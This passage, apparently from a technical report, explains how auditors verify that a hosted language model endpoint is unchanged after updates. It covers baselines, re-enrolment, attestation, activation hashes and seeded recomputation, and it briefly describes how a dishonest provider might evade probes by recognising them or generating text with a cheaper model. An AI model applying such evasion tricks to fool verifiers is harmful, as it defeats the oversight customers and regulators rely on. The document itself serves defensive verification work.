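The temperature change took long to detect because it shifts the answers only slightly. In the earlier example with three colours, lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 raises the share of "blue" from 77.1% to 81.7%. Detecting this on one prompt takes about 1,200 answers on each side of the comparison, and a whole fingerprint contains only 800 answers across all prompts. The alarm came after eighteen fingerprints, or 14,400 requests, which would have taken three days at one fingerprint every four hours.

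The system raised exactly one alarm per change and no false ones. But the tests were short and used a private endpoint, which probably varies less than a commercial service with many users, so they give little idea of the false-alarm rate over months of monitoring.

On commercial services, the results depended heavily on the host. In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues monitored several hosts of the open-weight model Kimi K2. Nearly every fingerprint of DeepInfra's endpoint triggered a change event, while the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, never triggered one. Running on a commercial service therefore does not by itself trigger change events.

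DeepInfra could have produced its record without repeatedly replacing the model. If it split requests between two set-ups, for example, the requests for one fingerprint might mostly reach the first and those for the next mostly the second. Leshin and colleagues acknowledge that such routing makes it hard to tell a changed endpoint from one that is always unstable. Re-enrolling after every alarm is useless on such an endpoint. The verifier could instead switch to a steadier host, or pool fingerprints from several days into one broad baseline, though that baseline would miss smaller changes.

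### Fixed and rolling baselines

*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) surveys methods for detecting changes in data streams. Some methods keep a fixed reference sample until someone resets it. Others use a sliding window, which moves forward with the data, or a growing reference, which adds each new observation. Kuang and Xia point out that after a change, altered readings enter a growing reference and make later ones look less unusual.

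A sliding window gives the verifier a rolling baseline, so small updates can add up unnoticed, as described earlier for logprob tracking. Suppose ten updates each raise the share of "blue" by one percentage point, taking it from 50% to 60% in total. The verifier collects 400 answers after each update and raises an alarm if two shares differ by more than about seven points, which gives a 5% false-alarm rate.

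| Update | Share of "blue" | Chance of an alarm, compared with the previous version | Chance of an alarm, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 6% | 6% |
| 3 | 53% | 6% | 14% |
| 5 | 55% | 6% | 29% |
| 8 | 58% | 6% | 62% |
| 10 | 60% | 6% | 82% |

With a rolling baseline, an alarm is barely more likely than if the model had never changed. The verifier would need about 39,000 answers per side to reliably detect a single step, but only about 384 to detect the total change.

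The verifier should keep both the original baseline and the latest accepted one. Comparing the endpoint with the latest baseline shows whether anything has changed since the last accepted version, and comparing it with the original shows how much it has changed in total. If the verifier used only the original, it would keep flagging changes it had already accepted.

Stability Monitor keeps its baseline fixed between change events, so a series of small shifts would eventually add up to an alarm. Making the newest fingerprint the baseline after an alarm is risky. If the alarm was false, that fingerprint is probably unusual by chance, so later ones will differ from it and may cause another false alarm. If the change was real but happened while the system was collecting the fingerprint, the new baseline will mix answers from before and after the change. Building the new baseline from answers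 collected after the alarm avoids both problems.

Re-enrolling on a schedule, say every month, has the same weakness as a rolling baseline if the answers come from the endpoint under test, because each new record includes any changes the monitor missed. Bruckner's recommended refreshes are much safer because his protocol enrols from a separate deployment that the verifier trusts, so a change at the suspect endpoint can't enter the baseline.

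### Where a trustworthy reference comes from

With an open-weight model, the verifier can enrol the fingerprint again from the same downloaded file. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, shows whether the file has changed. But the file doesn't determine the serving stack, which can matter a great deal.

In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the same weights on five inference engines and a reference implementation, always with the same type of GPU, greedy decoding and a batch size of one. On grade-school mathematics questions, a small DeepSeek model scored 78.5% with the reference implementation and 61.9% with the engine Ollama, which gave a different answer from the reference on 27% of the questions. The other four engines scored between 73.5% and 78.3%, so most verifiers would see a smaller gap. The researchers attribute the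 differences partly to optimisations and partly to default settings, which a verifier can correct. A verifier should therefore record the engine, its version and its settings along with the hash, and enrol from several plausible set-ups.

Auditors usually use the developer's own service as the reference for checking a reseller, but that service may change too. If a reseller fails an audit, the auditor should send the probes to the developer again before blaming the reseller. If the developer's new answers match the reseller's but not the stored ones, the reference is out of date. Official sources can also differ, as OpenAI and Azure did on GPT-4 in Bruckner's survey, so the auditor should find out which one the reseller uses.

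Direct customers of a closed model have no independent reference. Unless the provider supplies technical proof, such as hardware attestation, re-enrolment records only what the endpoint serves now. It can't show that the provider intended the change or that the new version is safe.

In August 2025, a new version of Anthropic's inference stack lowered the quality of some Claude Opus 4.1 responses for 56.5 hours before the company reversed the change, according to a company statement that Willison quotes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*. If a monitor had detected the fault and adopted the newest fingerprint as its reference, it would have recorded the faulty service as normal and might then have flagged the repair as a new problem.

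Earlier evaluations don't carry over to a new baseline. If an auditor tested a model for dangerous behaviour in March and re-enrolled it after a change in June, the June fingerprint identifies a system the auditor hasn't tested. Even a change of engine can alter evaluation results. Pape and colleagues found that the small DeepSeek model's vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass safety training, varied by 8.9 percentage points between engines.

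Repeating the evaluations after every update creates a multiple-testing problem, which *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) describes for software that keeps changing. Suppose each new version is slightly too dangerous and each evaluation has a 5% chance of wrongly passing it. Over ten updates, the chance of approving at least one such version is 40%. The auditor could instead divide 5% by 1 × 2 for the first update, 2 × 3 for the second, 3 × 4 for the third and so on, allowing risks of 2.5%, 0.83% and 0.42% for the first three. The total risk would then never exceed 5%, but each evaluation would need more test questions than the last.

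### A procedure for re-enrolment

1. Confirm the mismatch with new requests, some at another time of day and some from a second account in case routing is sticky. If there is a separate reference, test it again too. Then look for an announcement and ask the provider.

2. Keep the old baseline, with its probes, settings, dates and individual answers. If the provider later reverses the change, the old baseline should match again, and the earlier evaluations will probably apply again too.

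3. Record a provisional baseline straight away, so that a second change doesn't go unnoticed, but wait about a week before making it permanent. That would have been long enough for both the Opus 4.1 fault and the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew within four days. If alarms continue during the week, the endpoint isn't stable enough for a narrow baseline.

4. Collect the permanent baseline over at least 24 hours, to include both busy and quiet periods. An enrolment of 5,000 requests, the number Miao and colleagues use, comes to about 208 an hour. Compare answers from alternate hours to measure normal variation and set the threshold, then compare the first 12 hours with the last 12. If those differ by much more than the alternate hours do, collect for longer. A verifier who uses Chauvin and colleagues' border inputs must also search for new ones.

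5. Repeat the evaluations that matter most before relying on the new version. A developer might rerun the tests for output format and the most common tasks, while a safety auditor should rerun every test that supports the original finding. Until the results are in, the new baseline is useful for detecting further changes, but the endpoint remains unapproved.

6. Log when the first abnormal reading appeared, when the alarm came, what the provider said, which evaluations the verifier repeated, and who accepted the new baseline and why. The first two dates can be far apart, as in the temperature test, and any results collected between them may belong to the new version. If nobody found the cause, the log should say "unexplained", so that a later reader doesn't mistake acceptance for an explanation.

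## What can providers do to make verification survive an update?

An outside verifier can detect a change and record a new baseline, but only the provider knows what it changed. Providers could remove much of the guesswork by giving each version of a service an identifier that others can check. Ristea and Mavroudis call the property that such an identifier needs referential stability. An identifier has it if it leads to the same system configuration throughout a stated context, which might be a month, a country or a group of customers. In symbols, an identifier *i* is stable over a context *C* if

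$$r(i;c)=s \quad \text{for every } c \in C$$

where *r*(*i*;*c*) is the configuration that someone reaches by using *i* in circumstances *c*, and *s* is one fixed configuration. A name can be stable over a day and unstable over a year.

Git, the system most programmers use to track versions of their code, has three kinds of identifier. A branch name moves to newer code by design. A tag should stay on one version, but someone can move it. A commit hash can't point to anything else, because Git computes it from the content. The model name chat-latest works like a branch and a dated snapshot name works like a tag, but no model name works like a commit hash.

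Suppose an auditor finds in March that a model refuses 99% of requests for help with weapons, and a regulator relies on the result in September. The regulator assumes both that some configuration refused 99% of the requests and that the model's name still refers to that configuration. Ristea and Mavroudis call the auditor's claim bound if the name refers to the same configuration for as long as people use the claim, and unbound otherwise. An unbound claim may be true of the system the auditor tested, but nobody can tell whether it applies to the one customers now use.

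In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings, and a group of US state attorneys general demanded corrective action. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it remains unclear which version of Grok produced the images and which one xAI later deployed to fix the problem.

### OpenAI's configuration label

In November 2023, OpenAI began returning a short code called system_fingerprint with responses from some models. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) describes it as an identifier for the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other settings. A change in the code meant that outputs might change too. OpenAI expected infrastructure updates to change the code a few times a year.

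Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether the code works as a stable identifier. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they collected 69,600 responses from six OpenAI model names. They sent the same prompt every time from one US account, with a temperature of 0 and a fixed seed. They sent it in batches of 100 and averaged about two batches a day for each name.

| Model name | Share of the most common code | Different codes |
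|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 19% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 15% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7% | 223 |

Even for the model name whose codes varied least, two responses picked at random from the two months would have different codes at least 81% of the time. A verifier who recorded a new baseline whenever the code changed would rarely finish one before the code changed again. Codes also varied for the four dated names, which are supposed to refer to fixed snapshots.

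This means the code can't serve as a stable reference, but it doesn't show that OpenAI changed the weights. The code also covers infrastructure and settings, so a service that spreads requests over many slightly different servers would return many codes for one model. Ristea and Mavroudis define instability as reaching *materially* different configurations, but they counted codes without comparing the answers that came with them. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 19 OpenAI endpoints and found no large shift in log-probabilities on any of them, which suggests that many of the differences between configurations have little effect on behaviour. However, the two studies cover different periods, and Chauvin and colleagues ignored small shifts.

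The undated name gpt-4o shared 121 codes with the August 2024 snapshot and none with the other two GPT-4o snapshots, which fits OpenAI's statement that gpt-4o pointed to the August snapshot. If OpenAI had moved the name to another snapshot, comparing the codes would probably have revealed the change.

Matching codes don't guarantee matching answers either. In OpenAI's 2023 demonstration, five requests with a fixed seed and a temperature of 0 returned the same code but four different texts. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated and leaves it out of its newer Responses API.

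A more useful label would have separate parts for the weights, the system prompt and the serving software. A verifier could then ignore a routine rotation of servers and still detect new weights. OpenAI documents one field that works this way. If a developer requests a service tier, such as cheaper or faster processing, the response includes the tier that actually handled the request. This lets a verifier keep a separate baseline for each tier.

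### Snapshots, notices and change logs

The simplest remedy is for providers to offer dated snapshots, because a baseline measured on a snapshot should stay valid until the provider retires that snapshot or alters the serving stack. Snapshots are most useful if the provider keeps the old one running for a while after announcing its replacement. During the overlap, the verifier can measure the difference directly by sending the same probes and evaluations to both versions.

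OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised variants, and perhaps only two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance requires a faster schedule. A monitoring script can read shutdown dates from its list of models. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that three of the four dated snapshots in the study would shut down on 14 January 2027, which gave users three months' notice rather than six. It recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for all three. Some customers may be able to keep using an old model after its shutdown date by renting dedicated capacity, which would preserve an auditor's reference.

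Retirement notices don't cover changes made under a name that stays in use, so verifiers depend on change logs for these. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026. Three days later, it announced that it had fixed a bug in how both models encoded images, and advised anyone who used image inputs to rerun their evaluations. The model names stayed the same, and a fingerprint made from text prompts alone would probably have missed the fix. The log entry listed the date and the kind of input affected, so verifiers knew which results to discard and which tests to repeat.

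Change logs take little effort to keep, but they contain only what the provider has noticed and chosen to publish. Anthropic took weeks to find its faults in 2025, so it couldn't have logged them when they began. Customers also have to trust that the log is accurate. Probing alone can't verify the entries, because an uncooperative provider that recognises the probes can answer them with a different model from the one it serves to everyone else.

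### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation replaces trust in the provider's statements with trust in the company that made the chips. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator can't read or alter. When software starts inside it, the hardware computes a hash of that software, called a measurement, and signs it with a key the operator can't obtain. A customer can check the signature and compare the measurement with the one expected for the approved software.

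Cai and colleagues describe how to build a model endpoint this way. The processor starts a protected virtual machine and opens an encrypted channel to a similarly protected GPU. The measurement covers the core of the operating system and the start-up files, which include a program that checks the disk, so the guarantee extends to the inference software stored there. The inference program then creates its own encryption key so that customers can connect to it directly, without interference from the operator. Finally, it hashes the model's weights and confirms that a given model name always has the same hash.

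Attestation requires the inference software to be public, so that others can work out what its measurement should be, but the weights can stay secret. This makes it one of the few remedies that suit closed models. Customers could tell whether the weights are the same as last month's without learning what they are.

Cai and colleagues measured the cost on Llama 3 8B with one Nvidia H100 GPU:

| Measure | Requests at once | Without protection | With protection | Loss |
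|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9.2% |
| Wait for the first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16.2% |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15.4% |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 2.9% |

A busy provider would care most about the last row. But the test used a small model on a single GPU, and a large model spread over many GPUs might lose more or less speed. Ristea and Mavroudis also mention the costs of suitable hardware, engineering work and a key management system. Any router, safety classifier or system prompt outside the protected environment would remain unverified.

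A provider that attests its endpoint should publish and explain the new measurement after every update. A security patch to the operating system changes the measurement just as new weights do, so an auditor who accepts only the original measurement is relying on an exact-match check as brittle as any based on log-probabilities. Publishing the new measurement ties the update to a signed new identity with a known date, which gives the auditor more information than a failed fingerprint check would. The signature does not show how the new version behaves, however, so the auditor has to measure its behaviour again.

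This is true even if the hash of the weights stays the same, since Pape and colleagues found that a new inference engine alone can change evaluation results. Approved software can also contain bugs. Anthropic's TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token, and a server with that bug could have produced a valid attestation report throughout.

### Hashes of a model's internal activations

For open-weight models, a provider can return evidence from the model's internal calculations along with the text. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025) uses the hidden state from which the model computes its logits. In Llama 3.1 8B, this state has 4,096 numbers per token, which would take 8,192 bytes to store. The provider therefore keeps only the 128 largest, once every 32 tokens. Large numbers are less sensitive to rounding than small ones, which can cancel to exactly zero on one machine and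 not on another.

Storing the 128 values with their positions would take six bytes per value. The researchers instead treat each position and its value as a point on a graph and find the polynomial that passes through all the points. They store only its 128 coefficients, at two bytes each, and a two-byte number used in the encoding, for a total of 258 bytes.

The verifier runs the prompt and the finished answer through a trusted copy of the model and recomputes the hidden states. It then counts how many of the 128 values differ in their exponent, the part of a stored number that sets its rough size. It rejects the record if more than 38 differ, or if the remaining digits are too far apart.

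| Comparison | Values that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Same model, different GPUs or attention kernels | at most 28 |
| Hidden instruction always to praise tacos | at least 67 |
| Different model | at least 125 |

These tests produced no errors, but the wide gap between 28 and 67 is partly due to the size of the alterations. Ong and colleagues expect slight fine-tuning and minor prompt changes to be much harder to detect. They could distinguish an 8-bit format from BF16 only by a small margin. A record of this kind would probably tolerate a change of GPU that breaks an exact log-probability check, but it could miss a small update that logprob tracking detects.

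The records also don't prove that the advertised model wrote the text. A provider could let a cheap model write the answer, run the advertised model once over the finished text, and return that model's hidden states. *DiFR* argues that this removes the financial motive for cheating, because the provider has to run the right model anyway. But the paper also notes that reading a text is often three to five times as efficient as generating it, so a dishonest provider might still save money.

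*INTELLECT-2* (2025) used this method to train a reasoning model with text generated on contributors' computers. The developers didn't control those computers, so they had to check that each contributor generated the text honestly. Checking was up to 100 times as fast as generating, and they could reduce the work further by checking a random sample. They rewarded valid work and penalized invalid work, and contributors didn't know which batches would be checked. If a verifier checked 5% of batches, a contributor who cheated on 59 batches would have about a 95% chance of being caught.

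### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider prove that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing secret data. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that binds it to specific weights without disclosing them. It then attaches a proof to each answer, and anyone can check that the answer came from the committed weights. In principle this is the best remedy for closed models, because customers don't need to see the weights or trust a chip maker. After an update, the provider would publish a new commitment.

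The difficulty is how long the proofs take. Ong and colleagues cite zkLLM, a system that takes 986 seconds to generate a proof for one step of Llama 2 13B and 803 seconds to check it. At that rate, a 2,000-token answer would need about 23 days of generation and 19 days of checking. *DiFR* gives the same two figures but counts the 803 seconds as proving time, so the customer's share of the work may be much smaller. Either way, the provider's share takes too long to be practical. *DiFR* also cites a 2025 system that needs about 44 minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters.

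### Recomputing answers with a shared seed

The shared-seed method in *DiFR* needs no extra data from the provider beyond the text. The customer sends the seed with the request. Many inference engines sample by adding a random number to each logit and choosing the token with the highest total. A verifier with the same weights and seed can repeat the calculation and measure how far the provider's token falls short of the expected one:

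$$\text{gap} = \max_i\,(z_i + T g_i) - (z_t + T g_t)$$

Here *z* is a logit, *g* is the random number for that token, *T* is the temperature and *t* is the token the provider returned. In the example with three colours, at temperature 1, a seed might give these results:

| Token | Logit | Random number | Total | Gap if the provider returned this token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 2 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
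| red | 1 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 0 |
| green | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.9 |

An honest provider should return "red". Rounding could occasionally change the choice if two totals were almost equal, but it couldn't plausibly produce "green". The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares their average with that from honest set-ups.

This check is much more sensitive than comparing distributions of sampled text. It detected models with 4-bit weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting that a model stored its intermediate results for earlier tokens in 8 bits was harder and took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The evidence builds up slowly because a slightly altered model often returns the expected token more than 95% of the time.

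The seed also makes cheating harder. Without it, a verifier can still measure how probable the returned text is under the claimed model, but the researchers defeated that check by adjusting a compressed model's temperature until its text scored the same on average as the original's. The seeded check still detected the compressed model.

Verification works best if the provider discloses its set-up. When researchers accepted results from two types of GPU as honest, the normal variation for one Qwen model became so wide that they could no longer reliably tell a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0. Using the same GPU type and engine as the provider solved this. With batch-invariant kernels as well, the verifier could require an exact match.

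For an open-weight model, this approach avoids much of the trouble with expired baselines. The verifier stores no answers, because the trusted copy can produce the expected answer to any prompt. After an announced update, the verifier downloads the new weights and measures the normal variation again. The method also works on ordinary traffic, so a provider can't pass the check by recognising a fixed list of probes.

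The method's main limitation is that the verifier needs the model's weights. Customers of closed models therefore can't use it, though their providers could run it on their own traffic to find faults. In one test on Llama 3.1 8B, it detected a simulated bug from a modest number of tokens. The bug ignored the logits for 1% of tokens and chose at random among the most likely ones. Providers also have to accept a seed and disclose how they sample. Tests at temperature 0 don't need a seed, but if verifiers use only those, a dishonest provider could serve the right model only to requests at that temperature.

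### Checks that model developers supply

The developer of an open-weight model can help by publishing a reference for each release. Moonshot AI found that the quality of its Kimi models varied between hosts and that customers had no easy way to check this. Its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) presents an open-source benchmark for checking hosts. The benchmark focuses on tool calls, in which a model uses another program to do something such as run a search.

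EvalScope's *k2 verifier*, a version of the benchmark for another testing toolkit, sends 2,000 official prompts to a host and compares the host's decisions about whether to call a tool with stored decisions from Moonshot's own service. The main score is F1, which is twice the number of prompts on which both services call a tool, divided by the total number of calls they make. If each service called a tool on 1,286 prompts but only 900 of those prompts were the same, F1 would be 1,800 / 2,572, or 0.70.

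*DiFR* reports that some hosts reached only 61% to 72% similarity to the reference on tool-use statistics. A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a host swapped the model. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, Kimi K2 running on the vLLM engine at first gave very different results from Moonshot's service, which had made 1,286 tool calls with no formatting errors.

Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* introduces a broader successor, released with Kimi K2.6 in April 2026. Its six checks cover request settings, reading text in images, visual reasoning, long mathematical answers, tool calls and coding. The mathematics test uses long answers because they reveal errors that don't show up in short ones. Running all six checks takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, so they suit a new release better than hourly monitoring. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to test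 models so that they can find faults before customers do, and plans a public leaderboard.

Moonshot traced many of the poor results to users who chose the wrong sampling settings, and now enforces a temperature of 1.0 on its own service when the model is reasoning. This probably improves most customers' results, but it also prevents verifiers from using border inputs there, because they need a temperature close to 0.

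### What each remedy requires after an update

| Remedy | What it establishes | Main cost or requirement | What the verifier does after an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated snapshot with notice | Which weights the provider says it serves | The provider keeps old models running | Enrols the new version while the old one still runs |
| Change log | When and what the provider says it changed | Honest and prompt reporting | Repeats the affected tests |
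| Hardware attestation | Which software and weights are running | Special hardware, some loss of speed | Checks the new measurement |
| Activation hashes | That the text passed through the claimed model | 258 bytes per 32 tokens, a trusted copy | Obtains the new weights |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That the committed weights produced the answer | Many minutes per token | Obtains the new commitment |
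| Seeded recomputation | That the claimed model and settings chose the tokens | A shared seed, a trusted copy | Obtains the new weights and measures normal variation |
| Developer's benchmark | How closely a host matches the official service | About 15 hours on 16 GPUs for Kimi | Obtains the new official results |

For open-weight models, providers can combine seeded recomputation, which checks the calculation, with official benchmarks, which check the results on useful tasks. For closed models, providers could start with overlapping snapshots and detailed change logs, which need no new technology. Attestation would add the proof that those two lack. Whichever of these remedies a provider uses, an auditor who certified the old version must test the new one before extending the certificate.

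### Legal duties to disclose changes

Providers may have to disclose some changes by law. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires developers to disclose and justify any "substantial modification" to their systems, and the European Union's AI Act requires providers to document a model's architecture, training and data governance. Providers of models that have high-risk uses or pose systemic risks must also assess those risks and show through continuing audits that they comply.

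On this description, neither law clearly requires a provider to tell its customers about every change that would break a fingerprint. A new inference engine or a short round of fine-tuning might not count as substantial, and documents held for a regulator don't help a customer whose check has just failed. But if providers had to report every change in the serving stack, customers could miss the few that matter among dozens of routine log entries a day.

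Ristea and Mavroudis argue that the EU's approach depends on an audit staying informative until the provider declares a change. If a provider makes an undeclared change, regulators can either repeat the audit on a fixed schedule or treat every later use of the model as potentially uncertified. Both are expensive, and scheduled audits leave the periods between them uncovered.
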